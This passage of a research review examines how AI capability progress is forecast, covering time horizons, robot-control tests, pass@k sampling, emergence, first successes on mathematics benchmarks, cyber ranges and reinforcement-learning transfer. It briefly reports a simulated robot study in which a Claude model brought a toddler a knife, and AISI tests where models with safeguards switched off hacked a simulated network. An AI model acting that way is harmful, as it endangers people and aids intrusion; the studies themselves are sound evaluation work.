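On job tasks, the horizon grew faster while the odds of success grew more slowly. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. A slope of 0.08 is also far below the 0.25 that METR requires before it treats a horizon as meaningful. METR's comparison of domains has the same problem, because METR assumed the slope where it had only overall scores, and the resulting doubling times are only as reliable as that assumption.

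Horizon levels differ widely between job tasks and software tasks. Taken literally, the job-task curve puts the best models' horizon in mid-2024 at about 47 hours, while the 2023 versions of GPT-4 had software horizons of between 3 and 9 minutes. One year of progress can't account for a several-hundredfold gap, and nobody could have worked out either number from the other. Slopes varied even among the job tasks. Longer tasks had clearly lower success rates in about half of the 22 job families, which ranged from management to farming, but there was no detectable relation in the rest. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relation between human time and success "is not portable across labor market domains".

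### Waves, tides and the two kinds of competence

The paper's title contrasts two patterns of progress. In a crashing wave, models nearly always succeed up to a certain task length and nearly always fail beyond it, so each improvement suddenly brings a narrow band of tasks within reach. In a rising tide, success depends little on length and improves gradually across tasks of all lengths. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, with newer models outperforming older ones by about the same amount in log-odds at every length and by broadly similar amounts in most job families. The advantage of larger models over smaller ones from the same period was biggest on short tasks.

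A rising tide mostly deepens competence, because models become more reliable at kinds of work they could already partly do. A crashing wave broadens competence if the newly achievable tasks belong to families where earlier models failed, but deepens it if they are longer versions of familiar tasks.

The average success rate would rise gradually at every task length even if AI's answers to each job task changed from never acceptable to always acceptable on a date unrelated to the task's length. Repeated runs could reveal this pattern, but the study judged only one answer from each model to each example. It is therefore good evidence against sudden jumps in broad groups of tasks, but weak evidence against them in individual tasks.

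The study also includes few tasks that models could not already do. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 50%. The study excluded tasks where GPT-4 predicted AI would be of little use, and its examples left out anything that required opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88–97% on their tasks by 2030, but that projection doesn't apply to the work they filtered out.

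### Language models that control robots

Robot control is very different from office work, although language models usually do it by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice episodes per task, from which it kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

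GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A person could do any of these tasks in a few minutes, so the time a person needs can't explain the difference in success.

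Artificial Analysis also ran an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The nearest comparison for older generations is *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), which tested models from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview on several robots. No model ever got a simulated G1 to stand up from a collapsed position. However, the models had to work out for themselves how to move the joints, and scores in this study depended as much on the robot and the control method as on the model. The difference between the July and November results therefore doesn't measure four months' progress.

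The July study does allow a comparison with software. In one part, models steered a simulated four-legged robot through 11 navigation tasks, with a ready-made controller handling its gait. Combined scores hardly changed from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, then jumped with Mythos Preview. Yet METR's estimate of the software horizon had more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 alone, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. The flat average also hid gains and losses. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, scores rose by 24 points on noticing and correcting an incomplete turn but fell from 15% to 3% on getting around invisible walls.

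Tests that keep the tasks fixed are better evidence of progress. The robotics company XDOF runs 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 19.6% success rate, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before. All 143 earlier attempts to unfold the T-shirt had failed.

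The most direct evidence on whether a model's level in one domain predicts its success in another comes from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems. Playground compared 21 language models' scores on 13 coding benchmarks with their ratings on its robot index. The rank correlation was 0.81, so models that coded better usually controlled robots better. But the newest leaders rated higher than their coding scores predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above its predicted rating, which on this index means about nine times the expected odds of outscoring a rival. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above, or about three times the expected odds.

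Coding gains did not reliably predict robot gains from one model version to the next. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 and the robot rating by 317 points. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose by 20 and the robot rating by only 70. Playground believes that some developers now train their models specifically for robots, but its public data isn't enough to confirm this. If so, the recent jump in robot ratings came more from targeted training than from general progress.

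The timing of progress also differed from that in software. The best systems made no measurable progress on Playground's precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, while software horizons grew severalfold. Over the next three months, the best systems' odds of success on those tasks rose 21-fold. A forecaster who assumed similar growth in the two domains would have overestimated progress on the precision tasks in the first year and greatly underestimated it in the next three months.

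A model can handle a situation well when it is described in text but fail when controlling a robot in the same situation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first described in words and then in a simulation where the model controlled a robot. The models almost always acted well in the text version. In the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. But the results show that success on a written problem can depend on the description supplying information the model would otherwise have to perceive for itself.

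### Domains where every model scores zero

None of these methods can estimate a horizon for a domain where every model fails every task, because failures alone set only an upper limit. If the laundry task takes a person two minutes and the slope is 0.6, ten failures in ten episodes are compatible with any horizon up to about 36 seconds, including a thousandth of a second.

METR's study could not have included a domain where models had scored zero for five years, because it needed scores that a curve could fit. Comparisons of growth rates therefore leave out such domains, although these would be the clearest cases of stagnation. METR notes that the benchmarks also barely cover the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

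Similar growth rates aren't enough to predict when AI will first succeed in a domain like loading laundry. The delay of about two years for computer use was calculated from a measured gap in time horizon of about 50 times. The gap for loading laundry could be any size, and nobody can calculate the delay until some model gets a garment into the machine.

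## First successes on tasks that earlier models always failed

A model's first success at putting a garment in the washing machine would give forecasters something to measure, but they would rather predict when it will happen. Whether they can depends partly on whether earlier models had any chance of succeeding. A model that always failed may have had no chance, or it may have had a small chance that would have shown up only with more attempts.

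### Small chances that look like zero

A model that fails six independent runs in a row may still have a success rate of up to 39%. The limit is 39% because a model with that success rate has about a 5% chance of failing all six runs, since (1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05.

Some apparent first successes come on tasks that the older model could already do occasionally. Suppose an old model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each run of a task and a new one has 20%. With six runs each, the old model fails every time with probability 53%, and the new one succeeds at least once with probability 74%. The chance of both happening, which would look like a first success, is 39%. Across 20 such tasks, an evaluator should expect about eight apparent first successes, although the new model is only twice as likely to succeed on each run.

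More attempts reduce the problem. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task with independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. A task with a 1% success rate per run has a pass@6 of 6% and a pass@300 of 95%. To estimate pass@k, evaluators run a task n times, count the successes, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k runs that include at least one success. One success in 32 runs gives an estimated pass@8 of 25%. For a whole benchmark, they average the estimates over the tasks.

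Pass@k measures whether a model can solve a task at least once in k attempts. It is misleading on multiple-choice tests, where enough guesses will always include the right answer. A high pass@100 is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 100 answers is correct.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports the results of repeated sampling, with GPT-5 run 32 times on each of 290 FrontierMath problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers, typically large integers or complicated expressions, are almost impossible to guess. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if GPT-5 had the same chance of solving every problem.

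| Attempts per problem | Problems GPT-5 solved at least once | With an equal chance on every problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | over 99% |
| 32 | 46% | nearly 100% |

GPT-5 was close to the extreme where a model solves some problems every time and others never. The gain from allowing a second attempt implies a correlation of about 0.7 between its runs on the same problem, which matches the earlier estimate for GPT-5 on METR's tasks.

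Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, bringing the total to 132 attempts on each problem. GPT-5 solved none of them. For any one problem, 132 failures put the 95% upper limit on its success rate at 2.2%, so they don't show that the rate is zero. In an example Epoch AI gives, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time would solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach.

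### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that language models seemed to acquire suddenly, which they called emergent. On some tests, models did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain scale, and then improved. Text prediction improved smoothly and predictably as models grew, but no one could tell from that trend when an emergent ability would appear.

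Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the choice of score. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all of them are correct. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time succeeds in about 1 in 1,000 attempts. At 70% per digit, it succeeds in 3% of attempts, at 90% in 35%, and at 98% in 82%. A researcher who counted correct digits could have seen the model's steady improvement while the all-or-nothing score was still near zero.

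Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) object in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that people care about the all-or-nothing result in many practical settings, and that a smoother score doesn't always remove the jump. When they scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer on two standard tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the scores still stayed flat before they rose.

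The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Emergence* distinguishes three claims that people make about emergence: that models improve sharply with scale, that they have abilities nobody trained them for, and that they form internal models of the world. The review points out that the first claim assumes simpler models really lacked the ability. That is hard to establish from a handful of failures.

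If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a task, a forecaster can detect progress before the first success by giving partial credit or using a very large sample. If the partial-credit score is flat too, the forecaster needs some other early sign.

### Predicting an ability before models show it

Ruan and colleagues (2024) looked for an early sign of success in correlations across many families of models. They fitted their predictions to weaker models' scores on the same tasks, so the method works only once those scores have begun to rise.

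Hu and colleagues (2024) used large samples to measure success rates that ordinary tests would record as zero. Suppose three successive models solve a task in 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of attempts. Six runs of each would very likely produce 18 failures, but the true rates suggest that the next model will reach about 10%. The method requires many attempts, about 100,000 to find ten successes at a rate of 0.01%, and it can't reveal a trend if the true rate is zero.

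Snell and colleagues tried to predict emergence using models that still performed at chance. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to improve at an earlier stage than models that were given only a few examples in their instructions, and with more training examples the improvement began earlier still. The researchers measured this shift for different numbers of examples and used it to estimate the point at which a model without fine-tuning would begin to improve.

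They measured a model's general progress by its pretraining loss, L, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The score on a task is then

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at its floor, B, until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. With D fine-tuning examples, the point of emergence is

E = k · (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues estimated k, α and C from the fine-tuned models. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when models without fine-tuning would begin to improve.

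They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a series of openly available models. They fitted the formulas to versions with 3 billion parameters, saved at various stages of training, and checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted point of emergence was within 0.1 nats of the true one. (Nats are the unit of loss, and a fall of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text about 10% more probability on average.)

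The method could predict only a short way ahead. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, it worked with models that had used 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions. If developers quadruple their computing power every year, the MMLU result amounts to about a year's warning. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI, which had predicted scores using models that had used 1,000 times less computing power, on tasks where models had already begun to improve.

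On all four tests, larger models had already shown the ability, so Snell and colleagues were predicting a known result. They also made one prediction beyond existing models, for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of its problems. They predicted that emergence would most likely come at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against. The predicted gap between the 70-billion-parameter model and emergence was only 0.15 nats, yet closing it would take a model more than four times as large, so an error of 0.1 nats can be substantial.

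The method also needs practice examples with known answers, often several hundred, and access to the model's internals. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well on tasks that combine many skills, such as long tasks that a model carries out on its own. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the development of an ability or brings out one the model already has. They tested only models that differ in size and amount of training, so the result may not hold for models trained in other ways.

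Two studies examined the inner workings of small models during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked how models learned tasks such as copying strings and completing patterns. Each ability appeared abruptly, at a time that depended on the model's random starting values, and larger models acquired abilities earlier and more often. Each ability appeared together with an attention pattern, a rule for which earlier parts of a text the model draws on. When the researchers copied the pattern into an earlier version of the model, that version gained the ability sooner than it otherwise would have. At least for these simple tasks, the pattern was therefore a missing skill of the kind described in the earlier account.

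Changes inside a model can predict when it will gain an ability, even when the timing looks random from its behavior. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and tracked when each learned to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. A simpler component, which looks at the previous word or symbol, formed first. The models formed this component in almost the same order as they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). It typically gave advance warning equal to about 15% of the training run.

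The early sign could also mislead. Howe built an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful on its own, then prevented the models from gaining the full ability. The component still formed in all ten of these runs, giving a false alarm each time. A stricter rule, based on more of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. Howe's method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know, and nobody has a list of precursors for research management, for example. The warning also comes during a training run, so it helps the developer more than a forecaster looking years ahead.

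### A simulated network that defeated one model and not the next

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking abilities on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

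Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts, so its success rate is above 76% at the 95% confidence level. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and even if it made only three, its success rate is below 63% at the same confidence level.

The test conditions affect how far the result applies outside the simulation. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated defences and, unlike AISI's earlier ones, no weak route planted by the testers. But it had no security staff watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. If all three models had the same head start, the error doesn't explain the difference between them.

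Limits on time or money might partly explain the earlier failures. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with, or different instructions. AISI found in other research that raising the limit on computing power changes how difficult a task models can solve. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours.

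General scores had shown that hacking ability was growing quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that its own measure of time horizon on hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 security benchmarks into one score and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend.

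AISI was surprised even though it had its own horizon estimates. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." To predict from those estimates when AI would break into Zero Energy, AISI would also have needed to know how long a human expert takes to do it. The five months it took to build the network don't show how long a break-in takes.

Partial progress can be a more specific warning of a first success. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in an earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, but never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting only completed attacks would have missed Opus 4.6's progress.

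The average number of steps completed can overstate how close a model is to finishing a task. If every step were equally hard, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would finish about 22% of its runs, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, would finish about 46%. Opus 4.6 actually finished none, and Mythos Preview finished 30%. The samples are small, but both results are consistent with some of the later steps being harder than the earlier ones.

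### Claude Mythos 5 on METR's hardest tasks

In June 2026 METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved (METR, 2026). METR did not say how many, or whether earlier models had solved other tasks in the same families. The model may therefore have succeeded on new kinds of tasks or on harder versions of familiar ones.

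A few first successes are unsurprising in a set of tasks chosen for difficulty. Suppose earlier models never solved 12 of the tasks, and the new model has a 10% chance of solving each of them on any given run. With six runs per task, it would solve between five and six of the 12 at least once, on average.

METR described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" improvement. The general trend was therefore a reasonable basis for expecting a new model to solve some of the unsolved tasks, but not for predicting which ones. The 38 tasks were also too few and too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR saw weaknesses that can't be found by counting solved tasks. For example, the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on a separate open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

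### FrontierMath before and after

Epoch AI's October 2025 article also pooled the GPT-5 runs with 95 runs of other models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, although no single run scored above 29%. Models from different developers mostly solved the same problems. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model did. It was the only model with web search, so the others may have failed some of the problems because they lacked that tool.

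Epoch AI guessed that repeatedly running all these models would never raise the total above 70%. It suggested separating later gains into greater reliability on problems that some model had already solved and success on problems that none had.

GPT-5.2 Pro was much more likely to solve a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem if any model had solved it before. Before its run, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85%) but only 4 of the other 35 (11%), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Reinforcement learning may contribute to this pattern, since it strengthens solutions that a model already finds occasionally. When repeated sampling had produced no solution from any model, the next model was likely to fail too.

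That warning was soon out of date. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). On the easier tiers, 87% is about 248 problems. Models had solved at most 165 of these by October 2025, so Fable 5 must have solved at least 80 for which Epoch AI had recorded no success. The guess of 70% was about the models of 2025, so it doesn't conflict with this result, but greater reliability on the problems already solved can't explain Fable 5's score.

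Corrections to the benchmark complicate the comparison. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems, far more than the 10% it had allowed for in its estimate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones in the three easier tiers. As with the faulty tasks in METR's suite, a correction can create a first success without any change in the models. There were more corrections than the roughly 80 new successes, so some of those successes, and conceivably all, may be on problems that nobody could have solved in the earlier version.

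Other first successes don't require the skill that the problem was meant to test. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model appeared to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

The trend in overall scores did give warning of these successes. Epoch AI had projected that the best score on the easier tiers would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, which was reasonably close. The growth of software time horizons would have predicted the scores less well. The record on Tier 4 rose from 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro to 88% for Fable 5 in well under a year, a 16-fold increase in the odds of success. That increase would have taken more than two years at the pace of METR's software tasks, where the odds grow about 3.2-fold a year. The corrections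 may account for part of the difference.

### Counting the tasks that nobody solved

All three cases attracted attention because a model succeeded. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the same reporting bias in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A list of solved problems can't show how often first successes happen unless we also know how many problems models attempted.

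The remedy is to choose the unsolved tasks in advance. Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed or studied by Paul Erdős, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave five AI models one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and accepted only proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other models solved none.

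By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The fixed budget had therefore made the problems look harder to solve than they were. Requiring a computer-checkable proof may have had the same effect, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to put it into that form.

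The mathematics results give three rough counts of how often tasks with no recorded success later get one.

| Tasks with no recorded success | Number | Solved later |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, easier tiers, October 2025 | 125 | At least 80 by mid-2026, some possibly because of corrections |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, before GPT-5.2 Pro | 35 | 4 by GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Erdős conjectures, August 2026 | 68 | 17 by 29 October 2026 |

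The shares in the three collections range from 11% to more than 60%, over different periods and with different amounts of effort, so a forecaster can't simply apply the rate of first successes from one collection to another. All three come from mathematics with checkable answers, where developers have worked hard to improve their models. The rate could be much lower for work that can't be checked automatically.

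Success rates on some task families stay at zero while those on other families rise. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which differed sharply on Zero Energy, on challenges involving real software and hardware (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

| Level of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10 times |
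| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 times |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 times |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | Unknown |

A forecaster who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed at Zero Energy and at the Elite challenges could not have told which GPT-6 Astra would solve. Scores on the easier levels would not have helped much either, because GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, with no downward trend to extend to the Elite level.

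GPT-6 Astra may have made progress on Elite challenges even though both models scored zero. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate there was 0.1%, gains like those on the other levels would have raised Astra's to between 0.2% and 1%, and Astra would probably still have scored zero in a few dozen attempts.

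## Training experiments on transfer between task families

Test scores alone can't explain why GPT-6 Astra improved on most of Irregular's challenges but not on the hardest ones. Developers change a model's size, data and training between releases, so comparing two released models rarely shows which change produced a first success. Researchers can find out with a controlled experiment, in which they train a model on chosen task families and then test it on families they left out. Nearly all published experiments of this kind use small, openly available models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen series.

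### Why a family at zero gives nothing to learn from

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, so a program checks each attempt and nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the model attempts each problem several times. Training then makes an attempt more or less probable depending on how it compares with the others on the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the weight of an attempt as

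A = (r − m) / (σ + ε)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r across the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every r equals m, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

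A small chance of success helps training only if the model makes enough attempts. At a success rate of 1%, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, but at 0.01%, about one group in 1,250 does. The model's success rate on a task family can therefore stay at zero while training improves it on the tasks it could already sometimes do.

### New abilities or greater reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. They gave mathematics, programming and visual problems to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when one success in many attempts was enough (pass@k at high k). On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original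 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 hardest school mathematics questions that the original model could solve. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The programming results were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. In one experiment, longer training raised success on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

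An invented example shows what this could do to a time horizon. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 equally long problems. After training, it always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest, so it has changed from an even model to a patchy one, in the terms used earlier. Its average success rate has risen from 5% to 50%. If the odds of success rose by the same factor at every task length, the horizon on METR's curve, with a slope of 0.42, would be more than 100 times as long. Yet with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would have solved almost all 100 at least once, while the trained model would still solve only 50.

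Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), after training a model for much longer. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite its results on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the original model did poorly and the trained model solved problems the original could not. They add that such evidence usually comes from training on large, mixed collections of problems, which makes it hard to tell what produced the gain. The *ProRL* result is compatible with that of Yue and colleagues, because they left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the original.

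The answer may also depend on the kind of task. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. On held-out questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the model could solve 81 of 100 within 64 attempts after training, up from 77. It gained five questions and lost one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, and the effect is small in any case. On mathematics, which the training did not include, the model solved 84 of 100 problems both before and after.

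### Training a family up from zero

Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a collection of programming puzzles, partly to study task families on which a model initially scores zero. Some of the puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about designing factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining.

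In the HAS family, the factory must accept any robot whose tape contains a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions produced no improvement, as the formula predicts. Giving partial credit for each test a program passed allowed the model to learn something, but complete solutions remained below 0.01% of attempts.

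The model learned to solve the puzzles when training first gave partial credit and then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, it still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Its success rate then rose suddenly, which Sun and colleagues call "grokking", and it finished with 100% on the test puzzles. A forecaster tracking only complete solutions would have had almost no warning of this rise.

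The same training recipe failed on a harder Manufactoria family, PREPEND. Partial scores rose a little, then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Partial credit therefore helps only if earning it leads towards a full solution.

The HAS result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a first success where 12,800 attempts had all failed. But the model trained on 742 other HAS puzzles, so the result is evidence about the effect of training on a never-mastered family. It provides little evidence about whether progress on other families would have transferred to HAS.

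### Testing on families left out of training

In *OMEGA*, an earlier collection by some of the same researchers, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of transfer in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it on three kinds of new problem.

The first kind was a harder version of the training problems. Training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the next level by 53 percentage points for a logic puzzle, but by only 8 points for geometry. Gains also disappeared as difficulty rose. After training on the four easiest levels of a problem about greatest common divisors, the model scored 3% on the fifth, the same as before training.

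Other problems required two skills that the model had practised separately. Practice often raised scores on the separate skills a lot, in one case by nearly 70 points, but scores on most combinations rose by 6 points or less. Scores didn't improve on a problem that combined common divisors with the roots of polynomials.

The hardest test used problems that looked familiar but needed a different method. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero. Only one setting showed a noticeable gain, of 10 points, and there the model was still using the old method on variants simple enough for that method to work. On a matrix problem, training on the familiar method lowered the model's accuracy by 30 points from an initial 70%.

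DELTA's results on combined skills were much better. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using six task families with one complication each, such as gravity, a moving box or several balls. They then tested it on problems with two complications at once. On three such combinations, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%, without any training on them. This is the clearest case in this section of broader competence spreading to families left out of training. But success stayed near zero on problems with special starting conditions, such as those that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

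Sun and colleagues suggest that coding skills are easier to combine, because a program that handles two complications can merge two pieces of code the model already knows how to write. OMEGA's combined problems require the two skills to work together in a new way. The experiments used different models, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference in results.

Skills can also transfer between whole subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate a larger model's solutions. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks in each group.

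| Benchmarks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28% | 50% | 54% |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30% | 45% | 51% |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 46% | 21% | 53% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on other tasks, while training by imitation made performance on ordinary tasks worse. However, about two thirds of the gain in reasoning outside mathematics came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 11% to 65%. The original model may often have failed that benchmark for a simple reason, such as not giving its answer in a usable form. The average score on the other three reasoning benchmarks rose from 37% to 46%.

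The model scored above zero on all of these benchmarks before training, so the experiment is evidence of greater competence in subjects it could already partly handle. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently than those trained by imitation.

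### Knowing the parts is not always enough

A forecaster might expect AI to succeed soon on a never-mastered task family if it needs only skills that a model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found some support for this. They taught a model individual operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained operations. The model learned to chain operations in new combinations, including longer chains than it had practised. This ability also transferred to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic skills.

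But Yuan and colleagues report in a post about the work that practice on the separate operations did not produce this ability, and that the model had to practise some combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar benefit in mathematics. Practice on problems made of two linked parts raised scores on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Both models could already solve many three-part problems before this practice.

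*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested what happens when success on combinations of two operations starts at zero. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Qu prepared three small models differently, then gave them the same reinforcement learning on combinations. The table shows success on a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

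| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
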